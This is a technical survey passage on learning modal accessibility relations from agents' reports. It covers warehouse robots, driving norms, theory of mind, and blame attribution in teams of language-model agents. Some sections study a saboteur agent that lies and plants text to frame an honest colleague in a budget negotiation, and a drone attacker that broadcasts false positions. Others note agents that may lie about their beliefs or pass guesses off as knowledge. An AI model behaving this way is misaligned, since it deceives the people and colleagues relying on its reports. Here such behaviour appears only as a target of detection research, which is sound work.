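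The six case studies in Sulc's tutorial, which differ from those in its first version, illustrate this method. A simpler method does as well or nearly as well on every task. For a single box axiom, training does not need the box operator. The axiom is fully true exactly when every entry satisfies its own implication, so a program could add up the violations entry by entry and accept the same relations. The operators are more useful after training, when a program can apply them to the learned relation to answer questions that were not in the data.

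### What each robot can see

In the warehouse study, four robots watch eight shelves that hold four boxes, and every robot knows the number of boxes. A world is one placement of the boxes, so there are 70 worlds. The robots' cameras cover shelves 1–4, 3–5, 5–8, and shelves 2 and 7, respectively. A robot cannot tell two placements apart if they look the same on the shelves it sees.

The training program receives only the robots' reports and no information about what the cameras cover. In these reports, each robot states for each shelf that it knows the shelf is occupied, knows it is empty, or does not know. Sulc used the reports from 28 worlds for training and kept the other 42 worlds for testing.

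Training requires reports of both knowledge and ignorance. "I know that shelf 3 is occupied" is a box formula, □x, which rules out worlds where the shelf is empty. "I do not know whether shelf 3 is occupied" is a pair of diamond formulas, ◇x ∧ ◇¬x, which requires the robot to consider possible at least one world where the shelf is occupied and one where it is empty. Training on only the reports of knowledge made the relation empty, while training on only the reports of ignorance made every world accessible from every other.

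Sulc compared two ways of representing the relation. The free matrix has a separate number for every pair of worlds, or 4,900 per robot. The feature-based form computes each entry from the shelves on which two placements s and s′ differ:

A[s, s′] = σ(β − the sum of the weights of the shelves on which s and s′ differ)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each robot has its own β and one positive weight per shelf, so the four robots have 36 numbers in total. A large weight means the robot sees the shelf, because a difference on that shelf makes the other placement inaccessible.

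The feature-based form recovered every camera's view in all five training runs and reproduced every report from the 42 test worlds. The free matrix failed on those worlds. In one run, its rows for robot 2 were correct for 25 of the 28 reported worlds and for none of the others. No report covered the other worlds, so the entries in their rows kept their starting value of 0.02. This left almost no worlds accessible from them, so the robot appeared to know everything in those worlds.

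The feature-based form also depended on its starting weights. When these were lower, 20–30% of runs settled on a wrong set of shelves. Those runs had a training loss two to five times higher, so an analyst could detect and discard them without knowing the right answer.

Logistic regression, a statistical classifier, reproduced 99% of the test reports from the true contents of the shelves. But it predicts only reports about single shelves, while the learned relation can also answer other questions. Suppose robot 2 sees no box on shelves 3–5. The four boxes must then be on four of the other five shelves, so the robot knows that shelf 1 or shelf 2 is occupied without knowing which. The relation gave correct answers to all such questions, and to nested ones such as whether robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows that a shelf is occupied. Combining the classifier's single-shelf answers by fixed rules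 gave an accuracy 0.03 to 0.05 lower.

A Kripke model built by hand was also exact. It assumed that a robot sees the shelves whose contents it reports knowing in every reported world. Learning is therefore most useful when the relation is harder to guess. Even then, someone has to choose suitable features. The feature-based form succeeded because it correctly assumed that each robot sees a fixed set of shelves. For a team of language-model agents, the features might be the channels in which messages appear, and the weights would then indicate which channels each agent reads.

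### What drivers may do

In the pedestrian-crossing study, a program learns a norm from people who follow it. A world is one car's situation, including its position, the traffic light, whether there is an emergency vehicle and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. At each step, the car can stay or advance, and the program has to learn which of these moves the norm permits.

Under the hidden norm, a car may enter the crossing only when the light is green, no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres and there is no emergency vehicle, and it may not stop on the crossing. The program observes 300 simulated drivers who all obey the norm. In the data, pedestrians cross only when the cars' light is red, so about 81 of the 216 situations relevant to training never occur. These include every situation in which the light is green and a pedestrian is closer than 3 metres.

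Two axioms help fill this gap. The first is a rule supplied by an expert, "never be on the crossing with a pedestrian on it", which is correct but does not cover a pedestrian one or two metres away. The second is axiom D, which requires every situation to have at least one permitted move. When Sulc added D to the loss, three of five training runs satisfied it by permitting the forbidden move again. Sulc therefore built the rule into the relation, fixing access to every forbidden situation at 0, so that only a lawful move could satisfy D.

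The test used 2,000 new drivers per run, half of which broke the norm. Each driver's violation score was 1 minus the lowest permission among its moves. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violator has a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant driver, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Flagged: entering with a pedestrian on the crossing | Flagged: entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Flagged: compliant waits | AUROC | Share of compliant drivers flagged |
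|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on the drivers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Same classifier, with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Modal network with the rule and D | 100% | 29% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The classifier had never seen a pedestrian on the crossing at a green light, so it let cars drive on. Using the rule as a filter corrected this but also treated waiting as a violation, because no driver in the data had waited at green. In the modal network, D made waiting permissible wherever the rule forbade entering. The rule also somewhat affected nearby situations, so the network caught 29% of violations with a pedestrian one or two metres away, though this varied widely between runs (standard deviation 21 percentage points).

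The advantage over the filter is small in AUROC and larger in false alarms. Part of the gap in false alarms may come from the choice of threshold, because a move counts as forbidden when its permission is below 0.5, whereas AUROC does not depend on a threshold. No model learned that a car may also wait at green when pedestrians are farther away, because no driver did so and neither axiom implies it. A system that learns release norms from a team's past releases would have the same difficulty with permitted actions that nobody has taken.

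### Who saw what in a story

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe. In Sulc's study of it, a neural network learns the belief relation from text. In one story, Anne and Bob are in a kitchen where a ball lies in a box (event e1). Bob leaves, and Anne then moves the ball to a basket (event e2). A world is a set of events that may have happened, so the actual world is {e1, e2}. Bob left before e2, so he considers only {e1} possible.

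The program finds the events by matching sentence templates. The network estimates the probability that each person saw each event, and these probabilities determine the accessibility relation. From a world w, a person has access only to worlds that contain no events beyond those in w. For each such world w′, the program takes the probability that the person saw each event kept in w′ and the probability that the person missed each event left out. The smallest of these probabilities is the person's degree of access from w to w′.

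Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to Bob having seen e1 and 0.2 to his having seen e2. Bob's access to {e1} is then 0.8, and his access to {e1, e2} is 0.2. The ball is in the basket in {e1, e2}, so "Bob thinks the ball is in the box" is true only to degree 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Training on the correct answer, "box", lowers the 0.2, so the network learns who saw what without labelled observations.

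Training used only first-order questions, such as where Bob thinks the ball is. A fourth-order question asks where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the ball is, and the program answers it by nesting four box operators. The table gives the share of correct answers on stories generated from the templates of Hi-ToM, a published set of such questions.

| Method | First order | Fourth order |
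|---|---|---|
| Network with nested boxes | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Same network answering directly | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss 120B, a language model given the rule | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Exact rule, given who saw what | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact rule is that a chain of people believes the last event that all of them saw. The network reached an accuracy of 1.00 at every order when it was trained on a formula for this rule instead of through the soft box. Most of the network's errors therefore come from the soft operator. Sulc acknowledges that a parser could also extract the observations from such regular stories.

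The fourth-order score may also be weaker evidence than it appears. If four people watch the last move together, that single event settles what each thinks the next one thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events the successive layers of a question depend on. Hi-ToM has 75 fourth-order questions of the kind Sulc uses, in which the characters make no claims. Of these, 24 depend on one event, 39 on two, 12 on three and none on four. Sulc's generated stories use Hi-ToM's templates, so they probably share this weakness.

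You et al. also wrote questions in which every layer depends on a different event. When asked for a direct answer, GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. The researchers then had language models record who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and used an ordinary program to derive the answers from those records. Averaged over four models, this raised fourth-order accuracy to 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best prompting method. On a subset of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly when given correct records, so the remaining errors on that subset came from the records.

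These records include cases of unnoticed observation, which Sulc's relation cannot represent. Suppose Bob secretly watches through a window while Anne moves the ball from the box to the basket. Anne does not know that Bob was watching, so she thinks he still expects the ball to be in the box. But both saw the move, so the exact rule implies that Anne thinks Bob thinks it is in the basket. In Sulc's relation, the order of the names in a question never affects the answer, because the set of events that all the named people saw is the same in any order. The same problem arises when an agent reads another agent's log unnoticed. Sulc also leaves out lies and private messages, which would require another relation to record whom each person believes.

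Event models from dynamic epistemic logic can represent events that only some agents observe, provided someone specifies who observed what. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used such models to compute the correct beliefs at each step of 20,000 generated stories. They trained a scoring model on these labels and used it to choose among up to 1,024 attempts by a small language model. Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions rose from 36.8% to 75.0%. This gain may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best of several ways of combining the scores.

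The software that runs language-model agents often records which messages entered each context window. An analyst who has these records should compute the accessibility relation from them, because learning it from behaviour would only add errors.

### How a learned relation can mislead

An empty accessibility relation makes every box formula true, so every agent counts as knowing every statement, and every statement counts as obligatory. Training can produce an empty relation by lowering its entries toward zero, without learning anything about the agents.

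*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes the same problem in networks that learn from logical rules. In its example, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits without any labelled 6s. It has the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and it then never learns what a 6 looks like.

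Diamond formulas prevent this because they need at least one accessible world. The warehouse study had reports of ignorance, and the crossing study had axiom D and examples of permitted moves. Someone collecting reports from AI agents should therefore record what the agents say they do not know as well as what they say they know. The theory-of-mind study needed other precautions. In a pilot, Sulc multiplied the probabilities instead of taking the smallest, which made every entry tiny, and the network learned that nobody saw anything.

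An entry that plays no part in any violated axiom keeps its starting value. In the traffic example, a permission of 0.9 could mean that the evidence supported the move or that nothing tested it, and the matrix doesn't show which. An analyst should list the reports or rules that tested each entry and treat any entry with no tests as unknown.

Even when the data test an entry, several relations may fit equally well. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives conditions under which a network can fit its data perfectly and still learn the wrong concepts. The deployment example is similarly ambiguous. Suppose that in w1 the deployer reports not knowing whether the current version passes or whether the builder has pushed. Both reports fit a relation in which all three worlds are accessible, but they also fit one that leaves out w3, where the builder has pushed a sound version. Under the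 smaller relation, the deployer knows that any push must have broken the program, which the real deployer does not know. More reports of these two kinds would not distinguish the two relations. The deployer would have to report that it cannot rule out a sound push, ◇(q ∧ p).

Sulc and Naddour measured this problem in an experiment where they knew the correct relation. They hid a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) from the program and showed it only colourings in which joined points had different colours. From 60 colourings of a 16-point graph, the program recovered every line and added none. Larger graphs with many lines had fewer valid colourings to learn from, and the program made mistakes on them. If two unjoined points never share a colour in the data, the program cannot tell them from a joined pair.

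Before learning an accessibility relation, it would help to know whether the axioms and data allow only one. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that, for the related problem of learning concepts from rules, deciding whether there is only one answer is coNP-complete, which suggests that no method is fast in every case. They also give an algorithm that adds constraints until only the intended answer remains.

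**Imposed axioms.** Imposing frame conditions during training can make up for missing data. When reports covered only 10% of the warehouse worlds, penalising violations of S5 raised the free matrix's accuracy on the other worlds from 0.21 to 0.91. But S5 includes T, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, so the learned relation can no longer show whether the agent's claims to knowledge are reliable. When Sulc imposed S5 this way on the relation learned for a robot with a faulty camera, the camera appeared to work. An analyst should impose only conditions known to hold, and check the others after training.

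The mathematical form of the relation can also impose a condition unintentionally. Sulc and Naddour trained a relation on simulated aircraft engine data and found that it was perfectly symmetric, but their formula allowed no other result. In another experiment, a program had to put the scrambled sentences of a story in order. With a relation that could differ by direction, it ordered 79% of sentence pairs correctly. With a symmetric relation, which cannot distinguish "this follows that" from the reverse, it ordered only 58% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

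Checking conditions after training can also mislead, because a relation with mostly weak entries scores almost 1 for transitivity without being transitive in any useful sense. The score is the average truth of (A[u, v] ∧ A[v, w]) → A[u, w] over all triples of worlds. If A[u, v] and A[v, w] add up to 1 or less, their conjunction is 0 and the implication is fully true, whatever the value of A[u, w]. Sulc and Naddour recommend counting only the triples that test the condition, and comparing the result with the score of copies of the matrix whose entries are shuffled within each row. None of the relations they learned was clearly more transitive than its shuffled copies.

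Training fits the accessibility relation to the axioms even if the axioms are wrong. Suppose the deployer reports "I know that the tests passed", meaning the tests on version 1, and the analyst records this as K p, a claim about the current version. Training will remove w2 from the worlds accessible to the deployer. The loss can then fall to 0 even though the learned relation wrongly describes the deployer as having ruled out a broken release.

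Every operator ranges over a list of worlds that someone has to write down. Sulc and Naddour trained a compact form of the relation for up to 20,000 worlds on one graphics card. At that size, training took about seven minutes and 10.7 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the number of worlds roughly quadruples both time and memory, and they estimate that a 16-gigabyte card would run out of memory at about 25,000 worlds. Fifteen yes-or-no facts give 32,768 combinations, which exceeds that limit, so the analyst has to select a few facts, as in model checking. A fact left out of the worlds cannot appear in the learned relation, however many reports the agents provide.

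## Finding the agent responsible for a failure

An accessibility relation, whether written by hand or learned, describes what each agent knew, believed or had permission to do, but a debugger still has to decide which agent to change. A violated formula narrows the search because its operators are labelled with agents' names. For example, the release rule s → K_deployer p lets the deployer ship (s) only if it knows that the current version passes its tests (p). A violation of this rule in the log shows that the deployer shipped without knowing p, and when it did so.

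The formula does not identify a cause. Suppose the deployer ships a broken version in w2, after the builder has pushed version 2. The failure might not have happened if the tester had written "version 1 passed" instead of "tests passed", if the builder had announced the push, or if the deployer had asked for a new test. The deployer lacked the knowledge, but the best fix may be to change the tester or the builder.

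### What a contradiction between reports shows

Contradictory reports raise a similar problem. In Sulc's study of robots watching warehouse shelves, only robots 3 and 4 can see shelf 7. Let x be "shelf 7 is occupied". Suppose robot 3 reports that it knows x, and robot 4 reports that it knows ¬x.

1. Whatever an agent knows is true (axiom T), so K₃ x implies x.
2. By the same axiom, K₄ ¬x implies ¬x.
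3. x and ¬x cannot both be true, so at least one robot does not know what it claims to know.

The argument applies equally to both robots, so it can't show which one is wrong. Identifying the wrong one requires a further premise, such as the number of boxes. If the reports on the other seven shelves are correct and account for all four boxes, robot 3's report would add a fifth, so robot 3 is wrong. Even then, its mistake may be unrelated to the failure under investigation. For example, if a delivery went wrong at shelf 2, perhaps nobody used the report on shelf 7.

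In Sulc's theory-of-mind study, the further premise came from a network that had learned who saw which event in a story. Sulc changed one character's report in each of 200 stories so that it named the wrong container. In 97% of the stories, the character whose report conflicted most with the network's inferences was the one whose report had been changed, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### A robot with a faulty camera

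Sulc also gave robot 3 a camera that always shows shelf 7 as occupied. The shelf is empty in 35 of the 70 possible placements of the boxes, and in all 35 the robot falsely reports knowing that the shelf is occupied. In four of these placements, there are boxes on shelves 5, 6 and 8, and the camera shows a fourth on shelf 7. The robot therefore also reports knowing that shelves 1–4 are all empty, although the fourth box is on one of them, which brings the total to 39 false reports.

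Sulc trained an accessibility relation for each robot on the reports from all 70 placements, without imposing any axiom, and then tested axiom T by measuring how strongly each world had access to itself. The working robots scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and robot 3 scored 0.48. A perfect description of robot 3 would score 0.50, because the robot rules out the actual world in half of the placements. This was the only frame condition that robot 3 failed, so its reports can be modelled as beliefs but not as knowledge.

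Imposing T during training can either expose the fault or hide it. When Sulc required T to hold exactly, no relation could satisfy 39 of the reports, and these were the 39 false ones. When Sulc instead added the S5 conditions as penalties, which training can violate to reduce other errors, robot 3's score for T rose to 0.98. The only sign of the fault was then a slightly worse fit to the robot's own reports, 0.91 instead of 0.96. Training with penalties for only axioms 4 and 5, which hold for belief as well as knowledge, fitted all the reports and left the score for T at 0.49.

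All these tests require a record of what was really on the shelves. An analyst with that record would find the same 39 errors by comparing it directly with the reports. For a team of software agents, the equivalent record would be the repository and the test results. Without such a record, an analyst can find contradictions between agents but cannot check T.

### A saboteur in a budget negotiation

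Sulc and Naddour looked for a dishonest agent in a setting where nobody could check the agents' statements against a record. Six agents running on the same language model negotiated a $50,000 budget over 12 rounds, and one of them was a saboteur. Sulc and Naddour ran each scenario 15 times, three times with each of five models.

A text-entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, compared every message with the sentence "the budget is fair". This gave each agent a degree of support L and an upper limit U, equal to 1 minus the degree of contradiction. An agent that both strongly affirmed and strongly denied the sentence had L above U. Each agent's consistency score was 1 − max(0, L − U), so L = 0.8 and U = 0.3 would give a score of 0.5.

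The program then learned how much each agent should trust each of the others, using the axiom "if an agent trusts a colleague, that colleague is consistent". It named the agent with the lowest average trust as the saboteur. For comparison, a judge running on the same language model as the agents read the whole transcript and named a suspect. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 15.

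| Scenario | Full method | Classifier alone | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saboteur openly changes sides | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The saboteur drifts politely, and an honest agent is loud | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| The saboteur also plants text that frames an honest agent | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The difference between 12 and 3 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but it does not come from the modal logic, because the classifier alone did at least as well. This is because the axiom is fully true when trust in an agent is no higher than its consistency score, so ranking agents by trust or by consistency gives roughly the same order. Sulc and Naddour prove that a simple penalty without a box operator has the same solutions. They conclude that a judge with access to the classifier would eliminate the difference.

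The classifier helped because it compared each message with a fixed claim, so tone had little effect on the scores. It also scored each agent's messages separately, so text planted by the saboteur could not lower another agent's score. The judge's weakness depended on model size. In the subtle scenario, the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never identified the right agent, while the one with 14 billion always did. With today's much larger models, a classifier might be unnecessary for a case this easy.

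The modal layer records which messages made an agent's colleagues lose trust in it. It also makes the policy on forgiveness explicit. In the first scenario, the saboteur began to cooperate after round 8. It never regained its colleagues' trust when the consistency score covered all the rounds, but it did when the score covered only the last four.

However, consistency is a weak test of honesty, because a saboteur can repeat the same lie and an honest agent can change its mind after seeing new figures. Sulc and Naddour designed their own scenarios, so the results do not show how often real saboteurs contradict themselves.

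### Trust among drones

In another of Sulc's studies, the agents can check one another's claims against what they see. Five simulated drones must carry a baton past obstacles whose positions they do not know. Every drone broadcasts its position, which other drones it sees, and which parts of the map it sees as free or blocked. Three drones work properly, one is honest but inaccurate, and one is an attacker that broadcasts a false position and reports that the area around it is clear.

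The logic treats what a drone sees as knowledge and what others tell it as belief. A check fails when the two conflict. For example, the attacker claims to be at a point within another drone's view, but that drone sees nothing there. The inaccurate drone fails its checks only mildly because its errors are small.

Let M_ab be the total size of the failed checks between drones a and b, and let t_a be the trust in drone a, from 0 to 1. The program chooses the trust values that minimise

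Σ M_ab t_a t_b + 7 Σ (1 − t_a)²

where the first sum runs over pairs of drones and the second over single drones. The first term penalises trusting two drones that contradict each other, and the second penalises distrust.

The formula shows why a contradiction between two agents isn't enough to identify which one is wrong. With only two drones and M_ab above 14, the formula is minimized by trusting one drone completely and the other not at all. The penalty is 7 either way, so the starting values determine which drone is trusted. A third source of evidence breaks the tie. If one drone strongly contradicts four others that agree, the penalty for distrusting that drone is 7, compared with 28 for distrusting the other four.

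This amounts to a majority vote, which fails when the majority is lying. If three of the five drones told the same lies, the method would blame the two honest ones, because distrusting them carries a penalty of 14, compared with 21 for distrusting the three liars. Sulc states that the method assumes a single attacker. The same weakness could affect a team of AI agents that all run on one model, because they may share a false belief.

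Sulc compared several ways of deciding whom to believe over 100 rounds.

| Method | Share of rounds in which the baton arrived |
|---|---|
| Believe every drone | 0.02 |
| Drop the drone with the most failed checks | 0.34 |
| Use the three drones with the fewest failed checks | 0.86 |
| Learned trust | 0.99 |
| Know the drones' roles and the terrain in advance | 1.00 |

Dropping one drone removed the attacker in 98% of rounds, but the team then trusted the inaccurate drone completely, and handovers missed. Learned trust distinguished the attacker from the inaccurate drone. Final trust in the attacker averaged 0.01, and final trust in the inaccurate drone had a median of 0.53, while no working drone's fell below 0.74. The simple ranking also kept the attacker and the inaccurate drone from carrying the baton in most rounds, but it still gave the inaccurate drone's map full weight.

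A low trust value does not show whether a drone is compromised or badly broken. The team should ignore its reports in either case, but an engineer would have to repair a broken drone and investigate a compromised one.

### A team of code reviewers

Sulc's code-review study examines which reviewers' reports should settle a decision. It uses 164 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one of six types of bug, for a total of 328 proposed changes. The 17 reviewers are an automated test run and 16 reviewers based on language models.

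Each possible world is a hypothesis about a change, either that it is correct or that it has one of the six types of bug. For each reviewer, the program learns which reports are possible under each hypothesis. When a reviewer gives a new report, the program eliminates every hypothesis under which that reviewer could not have given it. The team merges the change if only the "correct" hypothesis remains (□ correct) and rejects it if only bug hypotheses remain (□ ¬correct). Otherwise, the team asks a more expensive reviewer.

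The automated tests never fail a correct change, so any change that fails them has a bug. Test failures alone settled 43.6% of the changes. On functions it had not seen in training, the whole cascade decided correctly for 86.7% of the changes. Merging whenever the tests passed would have been right for 93.6%. Logistic regression on all the reports reached 98.5%, but it needs a report from every reviewer.

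The cascade did worse than its cheapest reviewer alone because its learned relation treats each report as either possible or impossible for a given type of change. Training marks a report as possible only if the reviewer gives it for at least about 10% of changes of that type. If a reviewer wrongly reports a bug in 9% of correct changes, the relation treats that report as impossible for a correct change, so a single false alarm permanently rules out "correct". Sulc recommends keeping degrees of possibility where accuracy matters, or using the cascade only to choose which reviewer to ask next.

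For half of the changes, at least one reviewer also gave a report that contradicted its own relation. The cascade sets aside any report that would eliminate every hypothesis. Without that rule, accuracy fell to 0.781.

The learned relations are still useful as profiles of the reviewers. One reviewer saw test results for a different version of the code than the one it was reviewing, much like the deployer who read a report on version 1. Its profile shows that it also approved changes with almost every type of bug, so its approval can be disregarded. The same model approved changes nearly as indiscriminately when its test results were up to date, so current results alone would not have made it a useful reviewer.

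### Blaming a single step

Most research on finding the responsible agent uses no modal logic. It usually starts from the Who&When benchmark (Zhang et al., 2025), which contains 184 logs of failed runs, each labeled with the agent and the step at fault. The step at fault, called the "decisive error", is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Like knowledge in modal logic, this label depends on runs that did not happen, and the annotators judged from the logs what a correction would have done.

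The best language models of the time found the labelled step in fewer than 10% of cases. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the benchmark from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' instructions. They then reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the apparent errors in diagnosis came from the labels.

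Ma and colleagues found three sources of uncertainty, some of which affected the same logs:

- In nine logs, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In one example it looked for a web page first by scrolling and then through a calendar, and it made four attempts in all.
- In five logs, the fault lay between two agents. A coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
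- In seven logs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

They conclude that blaming one step is often ill-posed, because several different corrections can each rescue the same run. In the deployment example, if clearer wording, a push notice and a new test would each have prevented the release, the tester is responsible under the definition because it acted first, even though its report was true. Choosing the earliest step makes the answer unique, but that step isn't necessarily the best place for a repair.

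*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the labelled step by reasoning about causes. A language model lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of which steps depend on which. It links two steps only if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method then searches the graph around its initial suspect. It estimates the effect of step i by comparing two imagined runs, one with steps 1 to i corrected and one with only steps 1 to i − 1 corrected.

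This estimate depends on the order of the steps. If correcting either of two steps would repair the run, the earlier one gets all the credit, because the run is already repaired when the method reaches the later one. If both corrections are necessary, the later step gets the credit.

Averaged over six language models, DCFA found the labelled step in 44.79% of the shorter, automatically generated logs, compared with 32.28% for the best earlier method. On the longer, hand-crafted logs, it found the step in 20.69%, compared with 16.67%. The method receives the correct answer to the task, which someone debugging a system often lacks. It also uses a language model to predict the corrected runs instead of executing them. The scores therefore measure agreement with the annotators' judgements about corrections that neither the annotators nor the method tried.

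*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which avoids this problem by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails. It contains 12,326 failed runs with a known error, from 15 agent frameworks. Each label is backed by an observed change from success to failure, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make on their own.

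### Changing a step and running the system again

Ma and colleagues use execution to test a diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. Their system, DoVer, works in four stages:

1. It splits the log into separate attempts wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. A language model proposes a faulty step in each attempt.
3. The model writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent.
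4. DoVer restores the system to that step, makes the correction and runs the rest three times.

A hypothesis counts as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. Some hypotheses fall between these two, and the rest are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the correction. The success rates below are shares of corrected attempts, not of whole tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, which also wrote the corrections.

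| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Success rate | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a separate set of mathematics problems, 49.0% of the corrected attempts succeeded. An inconclusive result can still help a debugger. In one case, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool to do so. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

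A rerun can succeed by luck, because language models may act differently each time. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that ask the system to criticise its final answer, and neither of those methods rescued any of 26 failed tasks. The result suggests that correcting a step works better than criticising the answer, but it does not show how often an attempt would succeed if rerun without changes.

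Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the effect of luck directly. They collected 536 failures from three agent frameworks working on web tasks. Their software records every model output and tool result. To test a repair, it plays back the recorded results up to a chosen step and lets the agents act freely from there, so only the rest of the run can change.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
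|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart with comments from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart after the system reflects on its answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart without any guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method looks for symptoms such as a broken constraint or a plan that does not match the action, and gives the agent an instruction to fix the problem. It repaired more than five times as many failures as intervening at a random step. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the step and how much comes from the instruction.

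Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. The same instability could affect benchmarks such as Who&When Pro, because a repeated run can fail even if nobody inserts an error.

Some reruns succeeded without repairing the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but none of the agents' sources contained the data. A restarted system answered 30% and admitted that it had relied on general weather patterns. The evaluator accepted the answer. As with the deployer's lucky release in w3, the outcome was right, but the system still did not know the answer.

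*Introspecter* applies replay to debates between agents. Users mark the point where they think a debate went wrong, change what an agent said or held at that point, and run the later rounds again. People can also take part in the debates. An analyst could test directly for premature consensus by replacing one agent's early agreement with an objection and seeing whether the group still settled on the same answer.

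### Using a formula to choose the intervention

The two approaches have complementary weaknesses. A violated formula identifies what an agent lacked, but not whether that affected the outcome. Rerunning the system with a change can show whether the change affects the outcome, but someone has to choose which step to change and how. Some of the symptoms that Luan and colleagues used are close to modal formulas. In one failure they describe, a system stated a distance as if it came from a route planner, although no routing result had arrived. The condition "state a distance only if you know it" would flag that step.

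For the broken release in w2, a debugger could combine the approaches as follows:

1. Evaluate the rules at each step of the log and find the first violation. Here it is s → K_deployer p, at the moment the deployer ships.
2. List the changes that might have prevented the violation, and treat each as a hypothesis. One hypothesis is that the deployer would have waited if it had known about the push.
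3. Restore the recorded run to a point just before the violation and make one change. Adding the notice "version 2 is now current" tests the hypothesis. Adding "do not ship" does not, because it could stop the release whatever the cause.
4. Run the changed version several times, and run an unchanged version from the same point equally often.
5. Check the formula as well as the outcome. If the deployer ships without a new test, the rerun still violates the rule, even if the version happens to work.

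The unchanged runs are necessary for interpreting the result. Suppose a change passes the test if at least two of three runs succeed. If an unchanged run has a 10% chance of success, a useless change passes about 3% of the time, but if the chance is 50%, it passes half the time.

The change should come as late in the run as the hypothesis allows, so that most of the original run stays fixed. Luan and colleagues reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts when they replayed the recorded steps, compared with 67.97% when they restarted from the beginning. The advantage was larger when they could replay more steps. The debugger also has to restore the agents' environment to its earlier state. In one replay, Wikipedia returned an error for a request that had originally succeeded, because the site was limiting traffic. A debugger testing a release would need a copy of the repository and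 a deployment system with no real users.

If the deployer waits after reading the notice but usually ships without it, the missing information contributed to the failure. If the deployer reads the notice and ships anyway, the next change to test is a gate that blocks untested versions. If the notice and a clearer test report each prevent the release, the builder and the tester could each have prevented it. The debugger can choose whichever repair is easier to enforce without deciding which agent was to blame.

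## Testing whether the logic describes language-model agents

The choice between a push notice and a release gate depends on what the deployer knew and what it believed. Its knowledge is easier to establish. If p is "the current version passes its tests", an analyst can evaluate K_deployer p without a theory of how language models work, because it depends on the information that reached the deployer and on which runs were possible. B_deployer p depends on which worlds the deployer itself considers possible, and it is not obvious what that means for a language model.

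The knowledge-based systems of the 1980s stored facts and rules in a form that programmers could read. A "tell" command added a fact, and an "ask" command returned whatever followed from the stored facts. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no such store and no real equivalent of "tell". If a prompt states that a company has a new chief executive, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation, but its weights do not change, and the next user gets the old answer. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it is expensive and changes much else in the model.

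The belief operator has to refer to a running agent, meaning a model together with its current context, because two copies of the same model can hold opposite beliefs about whether the builder has pushed version 2.

### Three kinds of evidence for a belief

Suppose a debugger wants to know whether the deployer, when it shipped, believed ¬q, "nobody has pushed version 2". The evidence can come from what the deployer says, what it does, or what happens inside its neural network.

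The debugger restores a copy of the deployer to the moment before it shipped and asks it whether anyone has pushed. This takes little effort, but the answer can vary with the wording and between samples, and the deployer may lie. The question may also prompt the deployer to infer something new, as with algorithmic knowledge.

The deployer's actions are better evidence of what influenced its decision. It shipped without asking for a new test, perhaps because it believed ¬q, or because it thought a push quite likely but cared more about the deadline. Rerunning the release with a push notice added can help distinguish these explanations. If the deployer still ships, its original decision to ship is weak evidence that it believed ¬q.

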